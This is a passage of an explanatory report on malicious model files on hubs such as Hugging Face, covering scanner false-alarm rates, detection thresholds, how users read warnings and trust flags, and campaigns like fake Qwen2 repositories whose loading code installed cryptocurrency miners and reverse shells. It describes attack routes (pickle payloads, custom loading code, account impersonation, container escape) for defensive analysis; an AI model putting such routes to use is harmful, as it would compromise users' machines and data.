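Much less is known about the "caution" label, which is over 100 times as common as "unsafe" in the sample. Qin and colleagues do not report reading any of the 2,998 files with this label. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 500 hours. Nearly all are probably benign, but "caution" is a weaker claim than "unsafe". It means that a file contains something the scanner could not clear, which may be true even if the file is harmless.

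Zhao and colleagues' results show how much a total depends on what the researchers count. Their detector, MalHug, first searched for risky functions and features, and their main results table lists 3,960 uses in model files. MalHug then analysed the surrounding code, and experienced researchers reviewed what it flagged, ending with 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle-based formats and 15 in Keras models with Lambda layers.

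Nearly all of the uses on the list were harmless calls to `getattr`. Without them, the list would have had 185 uses, or about two for each malicious model instead of 44. These ratios don't measure precision, because one model can contain several uses, but they suggest that a single entry can cause most of a scanner's false alarms.

Protect AI's totals are much larger. By April 1, 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and had reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or nearly seven per flagged model. An issue can be any way for the model to execute code, so the total measures what models can do and is a poor guide to how many attackers there are. If malicious models were as common in those repositories as in Zhao and colleagues' survey, there would be about 180, or one for every 280 or so models Protect AI flagged.

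In an earlier count, Protect AI found that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models used functions able to execute arbitrary code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of these "unsafe". Protect AI had shown only that these models could run code, not that any of them were attacks.

### Choosing a threshold

Many detectors give each file a score and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold that the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign files. At the extreme, a detector that flags every file misses no attacks but raises a false alarm on every benign file.

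A scanner that matches function names has a threshold too, even if it calculates no score. A user who avoids every file marked "caution" or "unsafe" would reject 34% of the labelled files in Qin and colleagues' sample, compared with 0.24% for a user who avoids only "unsafe" files. The second user would have less protection. Someone who ignored PickleScan's milder warnings, for example, would have loaded the benchmark's two registry attacks.

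Some of the clearest measurements of this trade-off come from Python packages. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that scores packages using features such as calls to risky functions and signs of disguised code. They compared five thresholds on about 92,000 packages uploaded to PyPI over 37 days, 216 of which were malicious.

| Maximum false-positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Precision |
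|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27,478 | 208 | 8 | 0.75% |
| 10% | 9,152 | 196 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 781 | 180 | 36 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 92 | 124 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 35 | 77 | 139 | 68.8% |

Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% avoids 700 false alarms but misses another 88 attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who has to read the alerts and who the attacks harm.

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work. They introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues therefore suggest a false-positive rate of 0.1% for PyPI, which produces about two false alarms a day. At a minute each, these would take 15 minutes a week, but the detector would miss 57% of the attacks. The maintainers might still find this rate too high, since they said in an earlier interview study that even 0.01%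 would be.

The trade-off would be harder for a model hub, because malicious uploads would be rarer there than in this test, where about one package in 425 was malicious. At the 0.1% setting, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of about 4% on the imaginary hub.

Montaruli and colleagues also tried the detector on 1,596 package releases that a large software company might have installed during the same 37 days. At the 10% setting, it raised 46 false alarms, little more than one a day. None of the releases was malicious, so this test could not measure missed attacks, but the same setting had caught 91% of malicious releases on PyPI. The company could tolerate a much more sensitive detector because it had far fewer packages to check. Only 2.9% of its releases triggered false alarms, rather than the 10% the setting allowed, perhaps because most came from well-established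 packages.

Volume matters just as much for models. At the rate Ohayon and colleagues report, people upload about 50,000 pickle files to Hugging Face each week. A scanner with a 28.7% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 14,000 of them, and one with a 0.7% rate would wrongly flag about 350. A company that adopts ten pickle models a week could tolerate either scanner, since it would get about three false alarms a week from the first and one every three months from the second.

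*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that, twenty years after Axelsson's work, there was still no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. No single figure could suit every team. A team that can review 20 alerts a week needs a rate no higher than about 0.04% if it scans 50,000 files a week, but can tolerate any rate if it scans only ten.

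False alarms and missed attacks also harm different people. When a hub mislabels a benign model, the publisher loses users, and everyone has a little less reason to trust the hub's next warning. A missed attack harms whoever downloads the model. A hub can use a mild label when the evidence is weak, but it should need much stronger evidence to remove a file.

A company that blocks flagged models is itself harmed by both false alarms and missed attacks. A false alarm may delay a project or force its engineers to find another model, while a missed attack may expose its network and its customers' data. For most companies a missed attack is much worse, so they have reason to choose a sensitive detector setting.

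A researcher who hunts for attacks can tolerate even more false alarms, because each one wastes only reading time, as long as the researcher checks the file before accusing anyone. Casey and colleagues accepted about five false alarms for each attack they found. If a detector gives scores, researchers don't need a fixed threshold and can read files from the highest score down until they run out of time.

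### The cost of a miss and the cost of being ignored

A company might accept many false alarms because one compromise can be expensive. Suppose reviewing an alert takes ten minutes and costs $20. If one in 2,900 of a scanner's alerts is real, the company spends about $58,000 on reviews for each attack it finds. If one in 71 is real, it spends about $1,400. An attacker who steals the passwords to the company's servers could easily do more than $58,000 of damage, so even the scanner with more false alarms might be worth its cost.

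Protect AI adds that attackers can disguise a payload as ordinary code. A scanner that clears whatever looks harmless will therefore sometimes clear an attack. Flagging all code avoids that mistake. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) takes a similar view of detecting malicious operating-system commands. The base rate gave the researchers far more false alarms than they had expected, but they would still rather have analysts sift through the extra alerts than risk missing an attack.

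This reasoning holds only if the reviewer recognises the real attack when it appears. If one alert in 2,900 is real and each takes ten minutes to review, a reviewer would work full-time for about three months between attacks, and would have learned by then to expect every alert to be false.

A later version of Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* cites studies of people who monitor power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggest that most operators completely lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Axelsson knew of no such experiments in computer security, so the 50% figure is only a rough guide for people who review models. But in the worked example, far more than half of every scanner's warnings are false. Burglars exploit guards' loss of trust in alarms by setting one off during working hours, when false alarms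 are common.

JFrog says that so many legitimate models on Hugging Face are marked "suspicious" that users ignore the label. JFrog has a reason to say this because it sells a competing product, but the claim is plausible given how common the milder warnings are.

A sensitive scanner can be less useful than a more selective one if users ignore its alerts. Suppose, using invented figures, that one scanner catches every attack, but its users are so tired of false alarms that they act on only 30% of its alerts. Another misses 20% of attacks, but its users act on 90% of its alerts. If users are equally likely to act on real and false alerts, the first scanner stops 30% of attacks and the second stops 72%. A detector's false-negative rate is therefore not enough to predict how many attacks it will stop.

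A company can avoid the problem by automatically blocking every flagged model, so that nobody has to stay alert. False alarms then deprive it of safe models instead of taking up reviewing time. That loss may matter little if a similar model is available in SafeTensors format, but a lot if the blocked model is the only one for a scientific task.

Some users will ask for exceptions. Security teams commonly deal with false alarms by setting a detector to ignore particular cases, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) concludes that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception that lets one YOLO model use `getattr` does little harm if it applies to a single version of a single file, but an exception for the function in general also lets attackers use it.

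### Harmless demonstrations

All of these calculations assume that every file is either malicious or benign, but people disagree about some files even after reading them. These files are usually demonstrations, such as the model that opens the Windows calculator. JFrog considers that model a real threat and counts other scanners' milder label, "suspicious", as a mistake.

Researchers differ on what counts as a false alarm. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that flagged 144 of about 64,000 packages uploaded to PyPI. Reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious, a precision of 78%. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test packages that used suspicious functions without doing anything harmful. The other six were pranks, including one that started programs on the user's computer to display "Crazy Thursday" messages. The researchers counted the pranks as false alarms but still reported them to PyPI.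 Counting them as correct alerts would raise the precision to 83%.

The choice can change which tool looks best. DITTO with GPT-4.1-nano missed 24 files labeled malicious, all of them harmless demonstrations. The table shows how the scores change if those files count as benign.

| Version of DITTO | False alarms | Missed attacks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, demonstrations malicious | 7 | 0 | 0.966 |
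| GPT-4.1-nano, demonstrations malicious | 3 | 24 | 0.830 |
| Default, demonstrations benign | 31 | 0 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, demonstrations benign | 3 | 0 | 0.978 |

The version with GPT-4.1-nano goes from clearly worse to clearly better, although neither version's output has changed for any file. A full recount would give different scores because the benchmark contains other harmless demonstrations, but the ranking would still depend on the definition.

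The stricter definition makes more sense for someone deciding whether to load a model. Few people need a model built to open the calculator, so blocking it does little harm, whereas blocking a popular YOLO model disrupts real work. A false-positive rate counts the two equally. But counting demonstrations would inflate an estimate of how many criminals use model hubs. Zhao and colleagues list proofs of concept among the main types of malicious model they found, so their total of 91 seems to include some demonstrations.

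Publishers and users can also challenge a label. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* explains how to dispute a finding in Insights DB, the public database of Protect AI's scan results, which classifies models as "safe", "suspicious" or "unsafe". Reading the code can settle a dispute about what a file does. One test file on Hugging Face has a name that describes it as benign and any detection as a false positive. An attacker could choose the same name, but JFrog examined the file and found only an ordinary YOLO call to `getattr`. Reading the code would not settle the dispute about the calculator model, because everyone already agrees on what that model does.

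## Whether users can act on a warning

Reading the code settles most disputes about a label, but most people who see the label will not do so. Even with scanners, restricted loaders and trust flags, users must decide whether to load the model anyway. Deciding well takes much of a specialist's knowledge, and users usually get only part of the evidence.

### What the user sees

| What the user sees | What the user would need to know |
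|---|---|
| A list of imports beside a pickle file | What each function can do, whether the library needs it, and what arguments the file passes to it |
| A "caution" or "unsafe" label | Which scanner raised the alarm, what it found, and how often it is wrong |
| A request to set `trust_remote_code=True` | Which Python files will run, what they do, and whether the publisher can change them later |
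| Skops' list of types to approve | What each type can do during loading, and whether this model needs it |

The list of imports doesn't include the arguments, so a user can't tell a harmless `getattr` call from an attack without opening the file.

A label is simpler but can wrongly mark a file as safe or unsafe. Hugging Face shows the most severe result from any of its scanners, so one scanner can catch what another misses, but one scanner's false alarm also becomes the final label. Protect AI's scanner gave a "suspicious" rating to the two harmless Keras models that Digregorio and colleagues uploaded, but JFrog's rated them "unsafe" and wrongly reported malicious code in their Lambda layers. A user who checked the details would have seen the false warning confirmed.

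A reassuring label can be just as hard to interpret. The "safe" label on the two Skops attacks was based on a "no issue" result from Protect AI and a "not a model" result from JFrog. Neither scanner supported the format, but the label did not show this.

Skops requires the most from its users. Before loading a file, the user calls a function that lists every type in the file that Skops doesn't trust by default. The user is supposed to review these types and pass the approved ones to the loader, which otherwise won't load the file. To responsibly approve a class from an unfamiliar data-cleaning package, for example, the user has to find the package's source code and work out what the class could do with arguments supplied by a stranger.

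The list can also be wrong. Digregorio and colleagues used one of the flaws they found to build a test attack for which the list showed only Python's ordinary integer type, which nobody would have reason to refuse. The list now also includes any method that the file uses, which gives specialists better evidence but gives everyone else more names to look up. An older version of Skops let users approve everything at once by setting `trusted=True`, and parts of Skops' own code used this setting.

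The `trust_remote_code` flag is a single yes-or-no decision about all the loading code in a repository. Hugging Face warns users prominently about the flag, but Siddiq and colleagues found no such warning beside the example code on model pages. A user who copies an example with the flag already set may not realise there was a decision to make.

Users need no expertise to refuse permission for a model's code to run, but refusing helps only if the library then blocks the code. The configuration-file flaw in transformers affected even organisations that followed Hugging Face's security guidance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

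### A survey of 53 practitioners

Digregorio and colleagues surveyed people who work with machine learning to find out how security settings affect their confidence. They recruited participants through social media and by contacting professionals in universities and industry. They did not reveal that the study was about security, to avoid prompting security concerns. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Machine learning or AI was the main field for 33 of them, and cybersecurity for nine.

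Each participant saw four short Python scripts that loaded a shared model, two using Keras and two using PyTorch. The scripts in each pair differed in one security setting. Participants rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort, such as biased data, ethical concerns or the risk that the model would run arbitrary code.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Participants worried about arbitrary code |
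|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83.0%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (24.5%) |

If the settings had no effect on comfort, a difference as large as the one for Keras would occur by chance about three times in a billion, and one as large as PyTorch's about once in 200.

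Participants had some reason to feel more comfortable, since both settings block many attacks. But Keras's safe mode has flaws, and under it only four of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity and four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still mentioned the risk of arbitrary code.

The settings in the two unprotected scripts both allow a model file to run any code, yet 44 participants worried about this with Keras and only 28 with PyTorch. The names of the settings may explain much of the gap, since `safe_mode=False` sounds dangerous, while `weights_only=False` sounds like a technical choice about what to load. If so, many users judged the setting by its name rather than by what it does.

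The researchers also asked whether loading from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face, would change how comfortable participants felt. Of the 53 participants, 39 (73.6%) said it would make them more comfortable. This may be reasonable, because scanners do catch attacks, but they offer little protection against custom loading code, and the answers don't show whether participants knew that. Some may also have been thinking more of Hugging Face's reputation than of its scanners.

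Digregorio and colleagues describe their results as indicative, not representative. People who answer a survey on social media are not a random sample. Even if the 53 participants were one, the share of practitioners who find hubs reassuring could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. Participants also saw both versions of a script, which may have drawn their attention to the setting and exaggerated its effect. Those who didn't mention arbitrary code may have known about the risk but thought it small.

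The survey measured how people felt about code on a page, not what they do at work. No participant had to respond to a warning about a particular model. Nobody seems to have measured how often users load a model after seeing a "caution" label, or how often they are right to do so.

### What developers discuss

Online discussions give some idea of what happens when people encounter a trust flag in their own work. Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub forums for `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo`. They found more than 13,000 GitHub issues and 4,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), so they kept only those with one of the flags in the title.

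Two of the researchers then separately judged which posts were relevant. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so a different pair might have selected a noticeably different set. A senior researcher settled the disagreements, which left 612 items:

- 297 GitHub pull requests
- 222 GitHub issues
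- 39 Hugging Face forum discussions
- 27 GitHub discussions
- 27 Stack Overflow posts

The researchers read each item and labelled the concerns it expressed, refining the labels in regular meetings until new posts added no new ideas. They sorted the concerns into six broad groups.

| Group | Typical concerns |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | The model fails to load, a tool ignores the flag, or a hosting service blocks custom code |
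| Avoiding custom code | A leaderboard forbids the flag, or the developer looks for a way around it |
| Official support | The developer wants the model's code in the main library, or worries about long-term maintenance |
| Misconceptions | The developer misunderstands what the flag does |
| Security and trust | The developer fears malicious code, or doesn't know what "trusting" a model involves |
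| Usability | Error messages are unhelpful, or the documentation doesn't explain where to set the flag |

None of these groups concerns how to tell legitimate loading code from malicious code, though the group on security and trust comes closest. Some developers feared that a stranger's code might contain a payload. Others did not know which parts of a repository would run, whether anything would isolate the code, or whether anyone had checked it. Users need to know these things before they can start to judge the code.

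The most serious misconception was that the flag only lets the library read a model's metadata, such as its name and settings. Anyone who believes this will see no reason to inspect the code. Other developers confused the flag with choosing a version of the repository and thought that doing one automatically did the other. Some assumed the flag worked the same way for every model and framework.

Some developers avoided the flag by copying a repository and editing its files, or by changing the library to remove its permission prompt. Editing the files might lead a developer to notice something suspicious, but removing the prompt takes away the protection without reducing the risk.

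These discussions show what kinds of trouble developers have, but not how common each kind is among users. About 85% of the items were issues and pull requests, which come mostly from people who maintain software or report faults in it. Users who set a flag and had no problems would have had little reason to post. Searching for flag names could also have missed discussions of malicious models that didn't mention a flag by name.

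Developers often asked maintainers to add a model's custom code to the official library, so that users could load the model without the flag and would not have to judge the code themselves. The maintainers would review the code once for everyone, but they would also have to maintain it.

### Names and download counts

Users who can't judge the code often judge the publisher or the model's popularity instead. An attack that Pluto Security reported in October 2026 shows that these signs can be unreliable. Antipov (2026) describes the findings in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, written for the Russian news site SecurityLab.

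The attacker used seven Hugging Face accounts to publish 31 repositories, most of them posing as small test versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics processors. If they set `trust_remote_code=True`, the attacker's code ran before any model loaded. It installed a cryptocurrency miner, which used the victim's hardware to earn money for the attacker. Some versions also opened a reverse shell.

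The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 downloads by October 28, nearly 90% of the campaign's total. It contained no real model. The scanners from Protect AI and JFrog missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not recognise what the Python code did.

A high download count therefore did not show that the model was safe, or even that there was a model. It also did not show how many people the attack harmed, because, as Pluto Security warned, downloads are not infections. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. The researchers did see nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator stepped in.

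Checking the account name would have shown that the repository didn't come from Alibaba, but this would have helped only a little, because many people legitimately publish modified versions of well-known models under their own names.

Names are more useful when a repository imitates an official release. The fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter was at `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, while the real one was at `openai/privacy-filter`. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attacker had copied the entire description. The account name was therefore one of the few visible differences. OpenAI released the real model in late April 2026, and by May 7, when HiddenLayer identified the malware, the fake was already popular enough to look trustworthy.

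Hugging Face gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms their identity but doesn't mean that anyone has audited their code. If an attacker takes over a verified account, any malicious files they upload will appear under the same badge.

An account's history may not help either, because accounts are easy to create and rename. After Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts in the Qwen2 campaign, 19 more repositories appeared within days. The account behind the fake Llama model returned under a new name for its second upload, according to ThreatRoundup.

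Two checks that don't require reading Python would probably have exposed the fake Qwen2 model. First, the request to set the flag was suspicious, because the transformers library has supported Qwen2's architecture since early 2024 and an ordinary Qwen2 model doesn't need custom loading code. Second, the file list would probably have shown that the weights were missing or far too small. A benign repository can fail the first check, because publishers sometimes change an architecture or leave old code in place, but a user who doesn't need that particular version can choose another.

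### Signatures and pinned versions

A digital signature is stronger evidence of origin than a name. The publisher's software computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. If someone alters the file on a mirror or in a cache, the check fails. Checking cached copies matters because a program may keep loading one for months, even if the original repository is clean.

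A signature shows who published a file, not whether it is safe. The Qwen2 attacker could have signed all 31 repositories with valid signatures. The user also has to know whose key to expect, which is easy enough when the publisher is OpenAI but not when it is an unknown researcher.

Pinning a version means requesting a specific version of a repository instead of the latest. It prevents a publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, from changing the code a user receives after the user has approved it. Pinning would have weakened the main chat-template attack that Düzgün found, because a user who had pinned the earlier version would still have had the hidden program but would not have received the command that started it.

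Pinning a version keeps the code the user chose, including any attack already in it. It is therefore most useful after someone has reviewed the code, and much less useful to a user who pins the first version that works. A pinned version also misses later security fixes.

### Review and isolation

A hub can take the decision away from users by reviewing code before it lists a model. For example, the maintainers of OpenMMLab, a collection of mostly computer-vision models, review every contribution. This is practical partly because OpenMMLab is small; Siddiq and colleagues counted only 16 repositories there.

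Such a review may focus more on whether the code works than on whether it is malicious or insecure. Bandit flagged 12 of OpenMMLab's 16 repositories, though 86% of the findings were minor issues with `assert` statements. The more serious findings included four cases of loading untrusted pickle data.

PyTorch Hub also has a curated list, which publishers apply to join through a pull request. But its loading function accepts any public GitHub repository, so the list protects only users who stay within it.

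Isolation doesn't require anyone to judge the code. A user can load the model on a separate machine or in a container, an environment that restricts which files and programs the code can reach. If the environment holds no passwords and has little network access, malicious code has much less to steal and fewer ways to send it out. Setting this up takes system administration skill but not the ability to read model code, and the same environment can be reused for many models.

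Isolation limits harm but does not eliminate it. A container running a large model often needs access to a graphics processor, which a cryptocurrency miner could also use. The Qwen2 attacker later published a version with a script for escaping from a container and taking over its host server. A virtual machine is generally a stronger barrier than a container, and a separate computer is stronger still.

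The table compares these substitutes against three ways that Siddiq and colleagues describe for an attacker to reach users.

| Substitute | What it establishes | Malicious copy from a new account | Hijacked account | Altered mirror or cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known author | Which account published the model | Helps if the user checks the name | No help | No help |
| Download count | How often people or programs fetched the files | No help | No help | No help |
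| Signature | Which key holder signed these exact files | Helps if the user expects a particular key | Helps if the attacker lacks the key | Helps |
| Pinned version | That the user is requesting the same version as before | No help | Blocks later changes | Helps if the software checks the files again |
| Hub review | That a reviewer accepted the code | Helps if the reviewer spots the payload | Helps if updates also need review | No help |
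| Isolation | Nothing about the code | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

### Who carries the burden

Siddiq and colleagues compared how five hubs handled custom loading code as of October 2025.

| Hub | Checks on uploads | Warnings to users | Who mainly judges the loading code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review contributions | None documented | Maintainers |
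| Hugging Face | Automatic scans at every change | Banners, file labels and verified badges | The user |
| PyTorch Hub | No automatic checks | A prompt to trust the repository | The user |
| ModelScope | No documented scans | A warning about `trust_remote_code` after download | The user |
| OpenCSG | Optional content moderation | None documented | The user, with help from the community |

PyTorch Hub users most often have to decide whether a model's code is safe to run, because every PyTorch Hub repository in the study used custom loading code. The PyTorch Hub documentation does at least warn that "models are programs". Most users of Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG never have to make this decision, because custom loading code is rare on those platforms.

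Kaggle, a hub that Digregorio and colleagues examined, relies partly on isolation. Users can run models in notebooks on Kaggle's servers, which keeps a payload off their own computers without any setup. That protection ends when a user downloads the model and loads it elsewhere. Siddiq and colleagues found developers who could not run their models on commercial hosting services because those services restrict custom code.

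Hugging Face does far more than the other open hubs to inspect model files, but its users are in much the same position as ModelScope users when a model includes custom loading code. Its scanners did not flag the fake Qwen2 model, so the only protection left was the user's decision about `trust_remote_code`.
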